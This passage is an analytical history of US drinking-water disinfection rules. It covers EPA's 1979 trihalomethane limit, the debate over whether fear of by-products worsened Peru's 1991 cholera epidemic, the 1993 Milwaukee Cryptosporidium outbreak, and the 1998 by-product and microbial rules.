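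EPA said its limit of 0.10 milligrams per litre "should not be construed as an absolutely 'safe' level, but rather a feasible level". It considered zero the only totally safe dose of a carcinogen. Because the limit was an amendment to the interim regulations, the law required EPA to judge feasibility by the treatment generally available in December 1974, at a cost that large city systems could reasonably afford. The agency suggested 0.010 to 0.025 milligrams per litre as future goals that many utilities might reach as treatment improved, and urged even utilities already below the limit to reduce their levels further.

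In all, 243 commenters wanted 0.10 to be a goal as well, with no penalty for missing it. EPA refused, partly because only a few utilities had cut THMs voluntarily, even though the agency had been discussing them in public since 1976.

### The utilities' case for 0.3

The strongest opposition came from the Coalition for Safe Drinking Water, which public and private water utilities had formed to comment on the proposals. It wanted a limit on chloroform alone, no lower than 0.3 milligrams per litre. It argued that nobody had shown that chloroform caused cancer in humans or that the other THMs caused it in animals, that the NCI's experiment was flawed, and that the human studies were flawed or misread. It also said that chloroform had a threshold below which it was harmless, and that the models EPA used could greatly overstate the risk at low doses.

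Supporters of a limit of 0.3 milligrams per litre justified it with a dose of chloroform that a scientist named Roe had found to have no visible effect in animals, which they divided by 2,000 as a margin of safety. A 70-kilogram adult who drinks two litres of water a day at that limit takes in about 0.0086 milligrams per kilogram of body weight daily. Multiplying by 2,000 gives a no-effect dose of roughly 17 milligrams per kilogram a day.

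EPA rejected the calculation because it assumed a threshold, and the NCI, the Food and Drug Administration and several other federal bodies generally supported EPA's position. EPA added that most utilities were already well below 0.3, so such a limit would improve almost nobody's water. This second argument is weak if the coalition was right about the threshold, because most people's water then did not need improving. The disagreement depended on how chloroform causes tumours, which scientists were still disputing long after 1979.

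EPA had the stronger argument on the other three THMs. Some cities with bromide-rich water had little chloroform but high levels of the bromine compounds, in some waters more than 0.6 milligrams per litre, and a limit on chloroform alone would have required nothing of them. The bromine compounds also caused more mutations in bacteria than chloroform did. Nobody had yet tested these compounds for cancer as thoroughly as chloroform, so EPA was still relying on chemical resemblance and bacterial tests. Later experiments supported its decision. Singer cites government tests from the 1980s in which bromodichloromethane caused tumours in rats and mice and bromoform caused them in rats. According to *A review on the 40th anniversary of the first regulation* (2020), 20 of 22 by-products have proved carcinogenic in rodents.

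EDF, by contrast, argued that a lower limit was feasible. EPA agreed that the technology existed, but said it had stopped at 0.10 mainly because utilities facing a stricter limit might disinfect less well, rather than because of the extra cost.

### Protecting disinfection

A utility could meet the limit by using a disinfectant that forms fewer THMs, removing organic matter before adding chlorine, or removing the THMs afterwards. The cheapest way to change disinfectants was to switch to chloramine by adding ammonia. Chloramine practically stops THMs from forming but is particularly weak against viruses and protozoa.

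EPA's 1978 proposal had included national restrictions on utilities that changed their treatment to reduce THMs. They could not use chloramine as the main disinfectant, only to keep a residual in the pipes once the water was already clean. They would have to count general bacteria every day for at least a month before the change and six months after it. The proposal also capped chlorine dioxide, another alternative to chlorine, because its by-products might damage red blood cells.

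Fifty-five commenters opposed the restriction on chloramine, and many pointed out that utilities had used it for years without trouble. EPA thought most of the commenters had misunderstood the proposal, but it dropped all three restrictions and left the decisions to the states. Any utility planning a significant change in treatment to meet the THM limit first had to get state approval for a detailed plan. This requirement took effect at once, two years before the limit, because some utilities had already begun changing their treatment.

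The plan had to include a check of the system for sanitary defects and a survey of bacteria in the network before the change. It also had to provide for extra monitoring afterwards and a working disinfectant residual throughout the pipes at all times. States were supposed to require virus tests too for utilities whose rivers carried a lot of sewage. These requirements were sensible, but how well they protected people would depend on how closely each state reviewed the plans.

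The limit took effect after two years for systems serving 75,000 people or more and after four years for those serving 10,000 to 75,000. Together, these were about 2,700 systems serving nearly 80 percent of the people on community water supplies. The remaining systems, about 57,000, each served fewer than 10,000 people and were exempt unless their state decided otherwise.

EPA gave several reasons for exempting small systems. About 80 percent of them used groundwater, and their pipes were generally shorter, so they were less likely to have high THM levels. Most outbreaks caused by poor treatment already happened in small systems, and few of these had the staff to change their disinfection safely. The states also could not supervise 57,000 changes of treatment. Of the 158 comments on the size cut-off, 132 favoured covering every system, on the ground that the act was meant to protect everyone.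 That objection was fair for people in small towns that chlorinated river water. The exemption left their cancer risk, whatever it was, unchanged, though it also spared them a badly managed attempt to reduce it.

### Why limit THMs and not the rest?

EPA knew that THMs were only part of the problem. By November 1975 chemists had identified 253 organic chemicals in American drinking water, and most had never been tested for carcinogenicity. Setting a separate limit for each would have required decades of animal experiments.

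EPA had first tried a broader, indirect measure. In March 1975 it proposed a limit of 0.7 milligrams per litre on the total organic matter that a carbon filter could catch and chloroform could then wash off. The test missed the most volatile compounds, including chloroform, which was also the solvent. Several cities with results far below the limit still had potential carcinogens in their water. EPA dropped the proposal before the end of the year.

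THMs were a better choice because they were in nearly all chlorinated water, usually at higher levels than any other synthetic organic chemical, and a single chromatograph run measured all four. They also formed alongside a larger quantity of other by-products that chemists could not easily identify. If a utility removed organic matter before chlorinating, less of both the THMs and the other by-products would form.

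The reasoning is less secure for the other ways of complying. Blowing air through finished water removes THMs because they are volatile, but it would leave heavier by-products behind. A utility that did this could meet the limit but improve its water much less than people would assume from its THM measurements. Changing the disinfectant has a different problem, because every disinfectant reacts with organic matter to form by-products. In 1987 *Drinking Water and Health*, a report by the National Research Council's Safe Drinking Water Committee, noted that little was known about the by-products of chloramine and the other alternatives, although more and more utilities were using them.

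### What EPA expected it to cost

EPA estimated that 515 water systems would have to change their treatment. The equipment would cost $85 million, in 1980 dollars, and the total cost, including finance and running costs, would be $19 million a year. The average household served by one of these systems would pay about $1.40 more a year. A few systems with very high by-product levels would need carbon filters, which would cost up to $11.20 per household.

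These figures were much lower than those in the proposal, which had put capital spending at the equivalent of $210 million for the largest systems alone. Most commenters who discussed the costs had called EPA's estimates too low. The agency lowered them mainly because it now expected far fewer utilities to install carbon filters and more to switch to chloramine, a weaker disinfectant. In the final estimate, 319 of the 515 systems would change their disinfectant, 172 would make small adjustments such as moving the point of chlorination, and only 24 would use carbon or a similar treatment.

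EPA's only estimate of the benefit was a cost of about $200,000 for each additional case of cancer avoided. EPA counted only the reduction in THMs, not in other by-products. If the average case cost as much to avoid as the marginal one, $19 million a year would prevent about 95 cases a year among the 167 million people served by the systems covered.

That number deserves little weight. The Council on Wage and Price Stability, which reviewed regulations for the White House, had calculated that tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 would cost $6.3 million per additional case avoided, while extending the rule from cities of 100,000 people to cities of 75,000 would cost $12.2 million per case. It concluded that EPA could prevent more cancer for the same money by setting a stricter limit in fewer cities. EPA replied that the council had ignored how often treatment would push THMs well below the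 limit. In January 1979 the council conceded this and other technical faults.

The risk estimates were no firmer. Two National Academy of Sciences reports had used the same model, but their estimates of the cancer risk from chloroform differed by a factor of 8.5. Published values for avoiding one case of cancer ranged from $10,000 to $158 million. EPA said that a formal cost-benefit comparison was of limited use with such wide ranges, and that the law did not require one. The stronger argument for the rule was its low cost. At $1.40 per household, it would have been reasonable even if it prevented considerably fewer cancers than EPA thought.

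### What the utilities did

McGuire and Meadow surveyed 727 utilities for the American Water Works Association's research foundation and published the results in 1988. In Singer's summary, the larger utilities had cut their total THMs by 40 to 50 percent on average, and compliance had not been particularly costly. The median total THM level across all respondents was 38 micrograms per litre, similar to the results of 1970s surveys. Most of the improvement came from utilities that had started with high levels, which is what such a limit should achieve.

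The most common change, made by 150 plants, was to move the point where chlorine entered the water. An earlier study by Singer found that adding chlorine after the organic matter had settled out could reduce THMs by around 40 percent. Another 122 plants changed the dose of chlorine, and 100 added ammonia to make chloramine. Only 41 improved the removal of organic matter, although EPA had recommended this as a basic principle and it was the approach least likely to weaken disinfection. Ten installed granular carbon filters.

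In 1987 the National Research Council's committee wrote that its estimates of the risk from chloroform could not support the limit of 100 micrograms per litre and that the limit should be lowered. McGuire and Meadow found that going much below 50 micrograms would be expensive for many utilities.

Singer was more worried about the microbes. Moving the chlorination point downstream and cutting the dose can both lower the Ct. Many utilities had also made chloramine their main disinfectant, rather than using it only in the pipes. EPA's abandoned restriction would have forbidden this. In 1989 EPA issued stricter requirements for killing *Giardia* and viruses, and it appeared that many of the utilities that had changed their treatment to meet the THM limit might fail the new requirements. Singer thought their customers might have been at greater risk of infection in the meantime. The survey dealt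 with compliance and cost, so it could not show whether any of them had fallen ill.

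## Peru, 1991: did fear of by-products worsen a cholera epidemic?

By 1991, officials far from the United States had heard that chlorine formed possible carcinogens in drinking water. Cholera broke out in Peru that January, and in November the journal Nature reported, probably wrongly, that Peruvian officials had helped it spread by halting chlorination because of the cancer risk. The story became a stock example for critics of precautionary regulation. There is some evidence, however, that fear of by-products made it harder to get chlorine into the water once people were dying.

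### The epidemic

The US Agency for International Development sent two sanitary engineers, Haratani and Hernandez, to Peru in March 1991 to assess the water supply. Their report, *Cholera in Peru* (1991), describes the first days of the epidemic. On January 29 Chancay, a coastal town of 75,000 people north of Lima, reported 53 cases of diarrhoea. Chimbote and Piura, further up the coast, had outbreaks at almost the same time. Diarrhoea is common there in summer, so health officials at first saw nothing unusual, but on February 4 a laboratory confirmed cholera. This was South America's first cholera epidemic of the twentieth century.

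By the end of September, Peru had reported about 270,000 cases and 2,577 deaths. Ten other countries in the Americas had reported a combined 47,000 cases. Annual cases in the region fell from about 392,000 in 1991 to 113,000 in 1994, but totaled more than a million over those four years. The epidemic had reached 21 countries by 2000, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO).

Fewer than 1 percent of patients in Peru's reported cases died, compared with 30 to 50 percent of patients in the region's earlier cholera epidemics. Hospitals and clinics were good at replacing the fluid that patients lost. Haratani and Hernandez thought the medical response was commendable, but that the effort to stop transmission, especially through water, was quite inadequate.

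### How the story grew

*Risks Misjudged in Cholera Epidemic*, a summary from about 1992 on the swimming-pool website PoolSolutions, gives the main points of Nature's report of November 28, 1991. PAHO officials believed that a Chinese freighter had brought the bacteria to Lima's harbour and that people first caught cholera from raw fish. Old pipes and unchlorinated open wells then let the bacteria into the water supply. According to the summary, Peruvian officials had stopped chlorinating "many of Lima's wells" because of EPA's studies of THMs and cancer, but it opens with the much larger claim that they had stopped chlorinating much of the country's drinking water.

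Later versions kept the larger claim. *Cholera Epidemic in U.S. Courtesy of EPA "Science"*, another article on the site, blames the Peruvian government for "ceasing chlorination". In Reason's *Dirty Water* (1996), Michael Fumento wrote that Peruvian bureaucrats had "greatly reduced the chlorine pumped into the country's water supply". He quoted Enrique Ghersi, a Peruvian congressman, who blamed the deaths on "U.S. imperialism" in the form of EPA's statements about chlorine. Fumento was arguing against a rule EPA proposed in 1994, which he said would endanger American water in the same way.

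The Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry trade body, was more careful. Its *Drinking Water Chlorination White Paper*, written for water managers and health officials, attributes Peru's failure to disinfect only "partly" to concern about American reports of by-products. It still uses the epidemic to argue that preventing infection should come before reducing what it calls the hypothetical risks of by-products.

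This is weak evidence that anyone gave such an order. Neither the summary of the Nature report nor Fumento's article identifies an official who halted chlorination, a date when it stopped or a particular well.

### Chlorine in Peru before the epidemic

Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant (2005), in *The 1991 cholera epidemic in Peru*, examined whether fear of by-products had worsened the epidemic. They analysed investigations in Trujillo and Iquitos, reviewed the literature and interviewed leading Peruvian researchers on infectious disease. They concluded that nobody had decided to stop chlorinating because of by-products, and that there had been little chlorination outside Lima to begin with. They blamed the epidemic on poor sanitation, inadequate water treatment and pipes, and poor separation of drinking water from sewage.

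The engineers' report supports them, and is especially useful because it appeared in May 1991, six months before the Nature story. Haratani and Hernandez found that chlorination had been "an exception to the general rule" before the epidemic. In Chimbote, a survey in the first week of February found chlorine at two of the 15 working wells. In Piura, government investigators found it at one of 16, where the operators were not adding it properly.

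Lack of money explains at least some of this. A small independent water system near Chimbote, serving about 10,000 people, had received a gas chlorinator in 1985. Six years later the chlorinator was in excellent condition but had never run, because the system's managers could not afford the chlorine. A PAHO official told the Christian Science Monitor, in *Latin America's Sanitation Crisis*, that countries had invested in health before the 1980s but could not maintain their systems through the economic crisis. Haratani and Hernandez thought Peru needed to spend at least ten times as much on water and sanitation.

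Lima is the harder case because the narrower version of the story was about its wells. The city got about 60 percent of its water from a treatment plant on the Rímac River and the rest from 270 to 280 working wells. After the outbreak, the water company raised the chlorine dose at the plant and installed chlorinators on all the working wells, so Nature was probably right that many of the wells had been unchlorinated. But the need to install chlorinators suggests that many wells had none, or none that worked. If officials had simply halted chlorination, the company could have switched the old equipment back on.

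The wells would also have been an odd place to start for anyone worried about cancer, since groundwater usually forms fewer by-products than river water. The Rímac plant added chlorine before it removed most of the dirt, a practice that American utilities had been changing to meet their THM limit. These facts make the story less plausible, but they don't disprove it, because officials don't always take the chemistry into account.

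### Trujillo and Piura

The lack of chlorine seems to have mattered, whatever the reason for it. Investigators went to Trujillo, Peru's second-largest city, in March 1991 and found that it did not chlorinate its water. The province had recorded 16,400 suspected cases in two months, or 2.6 percent of the population, and 71 deaths.

The investigators compared 46 patients with 65 people who had no symptoms and no sign of infection in their blood. Of the patients, 58 percent had drunk unboiled water in the three days before they fell ill, against 28 percent of the comparison group. Their results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an exposure among the sick with the odds among the healthy:

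| Exposure | Odds ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking unboiled water | 3.1 | 1.3 to 7.3 |
| Drinking from a household container into which people had put their hands | 4.2 | 1.2 to 14.9 |
| Going to a fiesta | 3.6 | 1.1 to 11.1 |

The intervals are wide because the study was small, but the water tests support its findings. Average counts of faecal bacteria rose from 1 in the city's supply to 2 at the tap and 20 in household containers, so much of the contamination entered after the water had left the wells. Three samples of city water contained the cholera bacterium. Chlorine at the wells would have killed bacteria there, and any that stayed in the water would have given some protection later, though probably not enough for a bucket that a whole family dipped into.

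Piura was similar. *Cholera in Piura, Peru* reports 7,922 cases and 17 deaths within two months in a city of 361,868 people, and the investigators found faecal bacteria in six of ten wells. When Haratani and Hernandez visited in early April, ten of the city's 16 wells had chlorine, but they found no residual chlorine in their samples from the system. Some districts had running water for less than an hour a day. Local records also suggested that street vendors were spreading the disease, so drinking water was probably not the only route.

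Intermittent supply is dangerous because leaking pipes can suck in dirty water whenever the pressure drops. In Chimbote, many water pipes lay in the same trench as the sewers. *The Peruvian cholera epidemic and the role of chlorination* (Salazar-Lindo, Alegre and colleagues, 1993) describes a Peruvian health ministry study which found that leaks and illegal connections in Trujillo and Iquitos could undo the benefit of chlorination. Even in Lima, where the main plant chlorinated the water, 30 of 102 tests after the outbreak found no chlorine left in the pipes. Eight of 12 household cisterns contained faecal bacteria.

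Evidence from other countries also suggests that chlorine helped prevent cholera. In *Waterborne Cholera in Riohacha, Colombia, 1992*, Cardenas, Saad and colleagues (1993) reported that people who usually drank the city's unchlorinated piped water had 5.7 times the odds of cholera, although the confidence interval was wide (1.2 to 41.1). Mexico, which began its chlorination programme in 1991, kept its incidence below 17.9 cases per 100,000 people, according to *Cholera in Mexico* (2006). But Mexico also improved sanitation, public education and disease surveillance, so its low incidence cannot be attributed to chlorination alone.

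### Resistance after the outbreak

The best evidence that fear of by-products played any part comes from Fred Reiff, an engineer who worked for PAHO from 1981 to 1995. When cholera appeared, PAHO told its country offices to press for continuous chlorination of every water system. In *Detractors Continue to Challenge Chlorination as a Safe Water Solution*, Reiff (2010) writes that local staff soon met "pockets of resistance" among health officials in Peru and elsewhere. He visited some of these officials, who told him they were worried about by-products, especially THMs. Some thought people might sue them if they chlorinated. He thought no obstacle to chlorination was harder to overcome than these concerns.

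Reiff was there and spoke to the people concerned, so his account deserves some weight. But he wrote it almost two decades later, in a chlorine-industry publication, to rebut Greenpeace, and he does not identify the officials or their towns. He describes reluctance to start or increase chlorination after the epidemic had begun. This differs from Nature's claim and is compatible with the finding that nobody had stopped chlorination beforehand.

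Haratani and Hernandez, engineers who interviewed officials at seven government offices during the epidemic, give other reasons for the slow response. The health minister resigned in mid-March, leaving nobody clearly in charge. The national water agency had trained 23 engineers and technicians to install donated chlorinators but did not have enough money for their travel. Haratani and Hernandez's summary does not mention fear of by-products. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant accept that people raised such concerns, but think the concerns obscured more important obstacles. Some officials may have talked about cancer because it was easier than admitting that they had no money for chlorine.

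Anyone who did refuse chlorine for fear of cancer made a bad mistake. Reiff says THMs above the recommended levels were thought to cause one extra death per 100,000 people over 70 years. For Peru's roughly 22 million people, that comes to about 220 deaths in 70 years. At ten times that risk, the figure in one of the articles attacking EPA, there would be about 2,200 cancers, still fewer than the number of Peruvians cholera killed in eight months. Chlorine would not have prevented all those cholera deaths, but it would also have prevented some typhoid and other diarrhoeal disease every year.

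### What would settle the dispute

It is well documented that much of Peru's water had no chlorine and that contaminated water spread cholera. Fear of by-products probably made some officials resist chlorination after January 1991. There is no good evidence that this fear had led anyone to stop chlorinating earlier, and the claim makes little sense for most of the country, which had little chlorination to stop.

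The water company's records from the 1980s could probably show whether Nature's report was right about Lima's wells. A written order citing THMs, followed by a fall in chlorine purchases, would confirm it. The report was wrong if purchases fell only when the budget did, or if the wells had never had working chlorinators. Measurements of chlorine in the pipes are unlikely to help, because Lima did not routinely test for it before the outbreak. Tickner and Gouveia-Vigeant's study leaves more doubt about Lima than about the two cities they examined most closely.

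Even an order would not show how many people fell ill because of it. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare cholera rates in districts that drew on the affected wells with rates in similar districts that had chlorinated water. To measure the harm from the resistance Reiff describes, they would need to know when each town received PAHO's advice, when it began chlorinating and what caused the delay. It seems reasonable to guess that by-product fears accounted for a small part of the toll, but nobody can quantify that part without such records.

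### The World Health Organization's rule

The June 2026 edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* states that "disinfection should not be compromised in attempting to control disinfection by-products." The rule dates back to at least 1996, when Galal-Gorchev stated it on behalf of WHO's chemical safety programme in *Chlorine in water disinfection*. A later WHO report, quoted by GreenFacts, said more bluntly that microbiological quality "must always take precedence" where a choice is necessary.

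WHO's main reason is that the risks from by-products are "extremely small" compared with those from inadequate disinfection. Galal-Gorchev put the difference at several orders of magnitude. WHO also points out that microbes can infect many people before anyone detects the contamination. A utility usually has time to correct a high THM level but may not have time to correct a disinfection failure.

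The comparison of risks favours chlorination most where the alternative is untreated water, as it was in much of Peru. The Chlorine Chemistry Council cites an estimate that the risk of death from microbes in untreated surface water is at least 100 to 1,000 times the risk of cancer from known by-products in chlorinated water. That ratio does not apply to a utility that already disinfects well, which can still remove more organic matter before disinfecting without breaking WHO's rule.

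WHO's guidelines recommend protecting the source, treating the water in several steps and keeping it clean in the pipes, rather than relying on chlorine alone. According to Water Online (2026), WHO is preparing a fifth edition, for which it will review the evidence on by-products again.

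## Milwaukee, 1993: rules for microbes and by-products together

In June 1989 EPA told American utilities using river or lake water to remove or inactivate 99.9 percent of *Giardia* cysts and 99.99 percent of viruses. That October it circulated a draft rule on by-products that would have cut the limit for total THMs from 100 micrograms per litre to 50 or 25. Adding more chlorine and giving it longer to work would help utilities meet the first rule but make the second harder to meet.

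EPA's *Drinking Water; National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (1994), a proposal, describes how the agency tried to resolve the conflict. The 99.9 percent requirement was only a minimum, and EPA advised utilities with dirtier source water to achieve more. In 1991 it warned that utilities trying to meet new by-product limits might reduce disinfection towards the minimum and "possibly greatly increase microbial risks". It also worried that they would switch to ozone or chloramine, whose by-products nobody had studied as thoroughly as chlorine's.

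### How EPA compared the risks

Regli, Rose and colleagues (1991) published the usual method for estimating the microbial side in *Modeling the Risk from Giardia and Viruses in Drinking Water*. Regli worked on the by-product rule at EPA. For *Giardia*, the chance of infection from swallowing N cysts is roughly:

P = 1 − e^(−0.02N)

At the very low doses in treated water, the risk of infection is close to 2 percent per cyst swallowed. EPA aimed for no more than one infection a year for every 10,000 people.

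Suppose a river contains ten cysts per 100 litres and supplies a city of a million people, each drinking two litres a day. If treatment removes or kills 99.999 percent of the cysts, each person swallows an average of about 0.0007 cysts a year, and the city has about 15 infections a year. If the utility cuts treatment to the legal minimum of 99.9 percent, a hundred times as many cysts survive, and the city has nearly 1,500 infections a year. If the change also removed a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000, it would prevent ten cancers over seventy years. On these assumptions, the change would do much more harm than good.

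But the assumptions are weak. The 2 percent comes from an old experiment in which volunteers swallowed cysts. Many infected people never fall ill. Few utilities knew how many cysts their rivers contained, and the microscope tests of the time could not reliably tell live cysts from dead ones. The cancer estimates could be wrong by a much larger factor. EPA also had to guess how hundreds of utilities would respond to a new limit, since a utility that removed more organic matter would not need to weaken its disinfection.

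EPA's second computer model predicted by-product levels under different treatments. It was more useful for setting limits because engineers could check its predictions against measurements.

### The negotiation

By 1992 EPA could see no clear way to settle these questions itself, so it decided to use a procedure Congress had set out in 1990, in which parties with a stake in a rule negotiate its terms before the agency proposes it. Two mediation firms interviewed more than forty people that summer. Some thought utilities should make only small improvements until scientists understood the risks better, while others wanted a new approach based on removing precursors.

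The committee had 18 members, including state and local regulators, elected officials, water suppliers, and consumer and environmental groups. Chemical and equipment makers did not get seats, but they could contribute through a technical working group that estimated what each treatment would cost and achieve. EPA paid for three experts to advise members whose organisations had no experts of their own. This was sensible, because without that advice a consumer group could have done little to challenge the utilities' engineers.

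Formal talks began in November 1992. The negotiators soon agreed that nobody had much of the information needed to minimise both risks at once. They lacked data on the health effects of most by-products, the microbes in source water and how well different treatments controlled either. In December they had 16 proposals, which they merged into three in January. They rejected a "risk bubble", which would have capped the combined estimated risk from a utility's by-products, because too many individual risks were unknown and nobody knew how the chemicals acted together.

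In late February the committee agreed in principle on limits of 80 micrograms per litre for total THMs and 60 for five haloacetic acids. Members who wanted stricter controls feared that the others would never return to discuss a second stage. At the meeting of March 18 and 19, 1993, the committee therefore agreed that EPA should also propose second-stage limits, for large utilities using surface water, of 40 for THMs and 30 for haloacetic acids. These limits would be a starting point, and anyone who disliked them would have a reason to return and renegotiate. One member withdrew from the committee at the same meeting.

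The negotiation ended in June 1993 and produced three proposed rules. The first would limit by-products, the second would strengthen the 1989 requirements on microbes, and the third would make large utilities collect the missing data. The negotiators wanted the first two to take effect together, so that no utility would have to reduce by-products before the new microbial requirements applied.

### The outbreak

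In 1993, Milwaukee, Wisconsin, filtered and chlorinated water from Lake Michigan at two plants. On about March 23, four days after the committee's March meeting, treated water from the southern plant began to turn cloudy. Mac Kenzie, Hoxie and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the events in *A Massive Outbreak in Milwaukee of Cryptosporidium Infection Transmitted through the Public Water Supply*. Operators had switched in 1992 to a new coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so they settle or stick in the filters. They adjusted the dose but could not keep the water clear.

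*Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that causes watery diarrhoea, passed through the filters. Health officials noticed the outbreak only in early April, when many people were staying home sick. Laboratories identified the parasite on April 7. The city told residents that evening to boil their water and closed the plant two days later. Investigators never established where the parasites came from. Later genetic tests on a few patients' samples found a strain that mainly infects humans, which makes sewage a more likely source than cattle.

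Chlorine could not stop the parasite, which spreads as an oocyst, a tiny egg-like form with a tough wall. In laboratory tests by Korich and colleagues (1990), 80 milligrams of chlorine per litre took about 90 minutes to inactivate 90 percent of the oocysts. That is a Ct (concentration multiplied by contact time) of 7,200, while inactivating 99 percent of *Giardia* cysts in cold water takes a Ct of about 80. At an ordinary dose of 2 milligrams per litre, inactivating 90 percent of the oocysts would take 60 hours. Milwaukee's customers therefore depended on the filters, and any practical amount of added chlorine would have made almost no difference.

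The cloudiness of the treated water was a warning, but it did not count as an emergency under the rules. It peaked at 1.7 turbidity units. According to EPA, even the 1989 rule allowed single readings of up to 5 at plants of this kind, although it also required 95 percent of a month's readings to be no higher than 0.5.

### Were 403,000 people ill?

Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated the size of the outbreak from a telephone survey of 613 households in greater Milwaukee. About 26 percent of household members had had watery diarrhoea in March or April, which corresponds to about 419,000 people in a population of 1.61 million. The investigators subtracted 16,000 cases expected without the outbreak, assuming a normal rate of 0.5 percent a month, which left 403,000.

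Hunter and Syed (2001) criticized this method in *Community Surveys of Self-Reported Diarrhoea Can Dramatically Overestimate the Size of Outbreaks of Waterborne Cryptosporidiosis*. People who have heard about an outbreak are more likely to remember an upset stomach and to date it to the weeks of the outbreak. Diarrhoea is also common, and a background rate of 0.5 percent a month looks low. If the true rate were 5 percent, for example, the same survey would give about 258,000 cases.

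Blood tests suggest that infection was nevertheless very widespread. McDonald and colleagues (2001) tested stored samples from Milwaukee children for antibodies to the parasite. In the southern part of the city, the share with antibodies rose from about 16 percent to more than 80 percent in five weeks. Antibodies show infection, which does not always cause illness, so this result does not confirm the figure of 403,000, but it makes a small outbreak hard to believe. A few hundred thousand people probably fell ill, though even the first digit of the estimate is uncertain.

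The deaths are better documented. Hoxie and colleagues (1997) found 54 death certificates that mentioned cryptosporidiosis in the two years after the outbreak, compared with four in the two years before. AIDS was the underlying cause in 85 percent of those deaths. Healthy people usually recovered within a couple of weeks, but doctors had no effective treatment for patients with severely weakened immune systems.

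The outbreak was a strong argument for better filtration, which removes both parasites and by-product precursors. It was a poor argument against limiting by-products, though it is sometimes taken as one, because Milwaukee had not cut its chlorine to reduce THMs and more chlorine would not have helped. The negotiators had already agreed in March to ask EPA to propose several versions of a stricter microbial rule, but the outbreak must have made such a rule much harder to oppose.

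### Compulsory data, and a clause on competing risks

EPA issued the data-collection rule in May 1996. It required about 300 large water systems, with some 500 treatment plants, to take monthly measurements of by-products and the conditions that produce them for 18 months. Systems using surface water also had to test for bacteria, viruses and parasites. Some systems had to run trials of activated carbon or membranes so that they could install either more quickly if a later rule required it.

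The data arrived too late to inform the first by-product and microbial rules. Delays in issuing the monitoring rule, approving laboratories and reviewing sampling plans postponed most of the monitoring until July 1997. Meanwhile, Congress had amended the Safe Drinking Water Act and required EPA to finish the first rules by November 1998. EPA formed a new 17-member advisory committee, which met five times between March and July 1997 and used what other evidence it could find. The compulsory data were used for the second stage of rules instead.

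The 1996 amendments also let EPA balance one contaminant against another, which the law had not explicitly addressed before. Congress separately allowed EPA to relax a limit if the benefits did not justify the cost, but barred it from using that power for the two planned stages of by-product limits or for *Cryptosporidium*. EPA could therefore weaken a by-product limit to protect people from infection, but it could not use the new cost power to weaken one because it was expensive.

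### Why 80 and 60?

In December 1998 EPA adopted the negotiators' limits of 80 and 60 micrograms per litre. The limits came from an estimate of what utilities could achieve with chlorine and better removal of organic matter. The key treatment was "enhanced coagulation", adding more coagulant than a plant needs to clear the water so that more dissolved organic matter settles out.

The technical group modelled what would happen if surface-water plants that did not soften their water adopted this treatment. It predicted that 90 percent of them would have THMs of 58 micrograms per litre or less and haloacetic acids of 37 or less. These levels were below 64 and 48, the targets the group assumed a cautious utility would set at 80 percent of each limit. About nine in ten of these plants could therefore comply without giving up chlorine or buying expensive equipment.

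Activated carbon or membranes would have allowed much lower limits, and some negotiators wanted EPA to require them. Others objected that a utility does not have to use the treatment on which a limit is based. Many utilities would have met limits of 40 and 30 by using ozone or chloramine, because these were cheaper than carbon, and would have replaced a known set of by-products in their customers' water with a less familiar one. This was a good reason to wait for more evidence in 1993, but it becomes weaker the longer regulators take to collect it.

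The 1998 rule covered utilities of all sizes that added a disinfectant, adding about 20 million households that the 1979 rule had not covered. It also limited bromate, which ozone can produce, and chlorite, which comes from chlorine dioxide. For the first time, EPA set maximum levels for the disinfectants themselves.

### Removing the precursors

EPA did not rely on the by-product limits alone. It also required most surface-water plants with conventional filtration to remove a set share of organic carbon, even if they already met the limits. Plants with very clean water or very low by-products could avoid this requirement. EPA gives the required percentages in the final rule:

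| Organic carbon in source water (mg/L) | Alkalinity up to 60 mg/L | Alkalinity over 60 to 120 mg/L | Alkalinity over 120 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 to 4 | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| Over 4 to 8 | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Over 8 | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The targets are lower for alkaline water because coagulants remove organic matter best at a fairly low pH, and alkalinity resists a drop in pH. For each month, a utility divides the percentage of organic carbon it removed by the percentage required, and the average of these ratios over a year must be at least 1. In a worked example from the 1994 proposal, a plant reduces organic carbon from 8.2 to 4.6 milligrams per litre in October. That is a 44 percent reduction against a target of 40 percent, so the ratio is 1.10. The plant misses its target in four months but still passes, with a yearly average of about 1.04.

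This requirement probably did more to resolve the conflict than the limits did. EPA describes a full-scale test in which a plant raised its dose of alum, a common coagulant, from 10 to 40 milligrams per litre. The share of organic carbon removed rose from 25 to 50 percent. THMs measured after chlorination fell from 86 to 55 micrograms per litre, and haloacetic acids fell from 50 to 29.

Enhanced coagulation removes organic matter but leaves the bromide, so bromine reacts with a larger share of the organic matter that remains. In tests of 16 waters, chloroform fell by a median of 65 percent, but some bromine-containing THMs increased in some waters. The health risks of many brominated by-products were unknown, which the negotiators accepted because they expected few utilities to be affected.

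The second drawback is that operators may kill fewer microbes at the plant without noticing. They often set the chlorine dose by checking how much chlorine is left in the pipes. When cleaner water uses up less chlorine, a smaller dose can leave the same amount.

### The disinfection benchmark

EPA dealt with that danger in a companion rule on microbes, issued the same day in 1998. A large surface-water utility whose by-products were at or above 80 percent of either limit had to calculate how much *Giardia* its plant inactivated each day for a year, using the chlorine concentration, contact time, temperature and pH. The lowest monthly average became the plant's "benchmark".

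Before it moved the point of chlorination, changed disinfectant or made another significant change, the utility had to calculate the effect on this benchmark and consult the state. The state could accept less disinfection if the source water was clean or the filters were good, but a utility could no longer reduce protection by accident, as Singer feared some had done after 1979. Because the benchmark was based on a plant's past practice, it gave little protection to customers of a plant that was already disinfecting badly.

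The same rule required large filtered systems to remove 99 percent of *Cryptosporidium*. It lowered the cloudiness allowed in 95 percent of monthly readings from 0.5 to 0.3 units. It also lowered the maximum from 5 units to 1, a limit Milwaukee's water would have exceeded. Plants also had to monitor each filter separately, because mixing the water from all the filters can hide a failing one. EPA extended similar requirements to smaller systems in 2002.

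### A limit at each site

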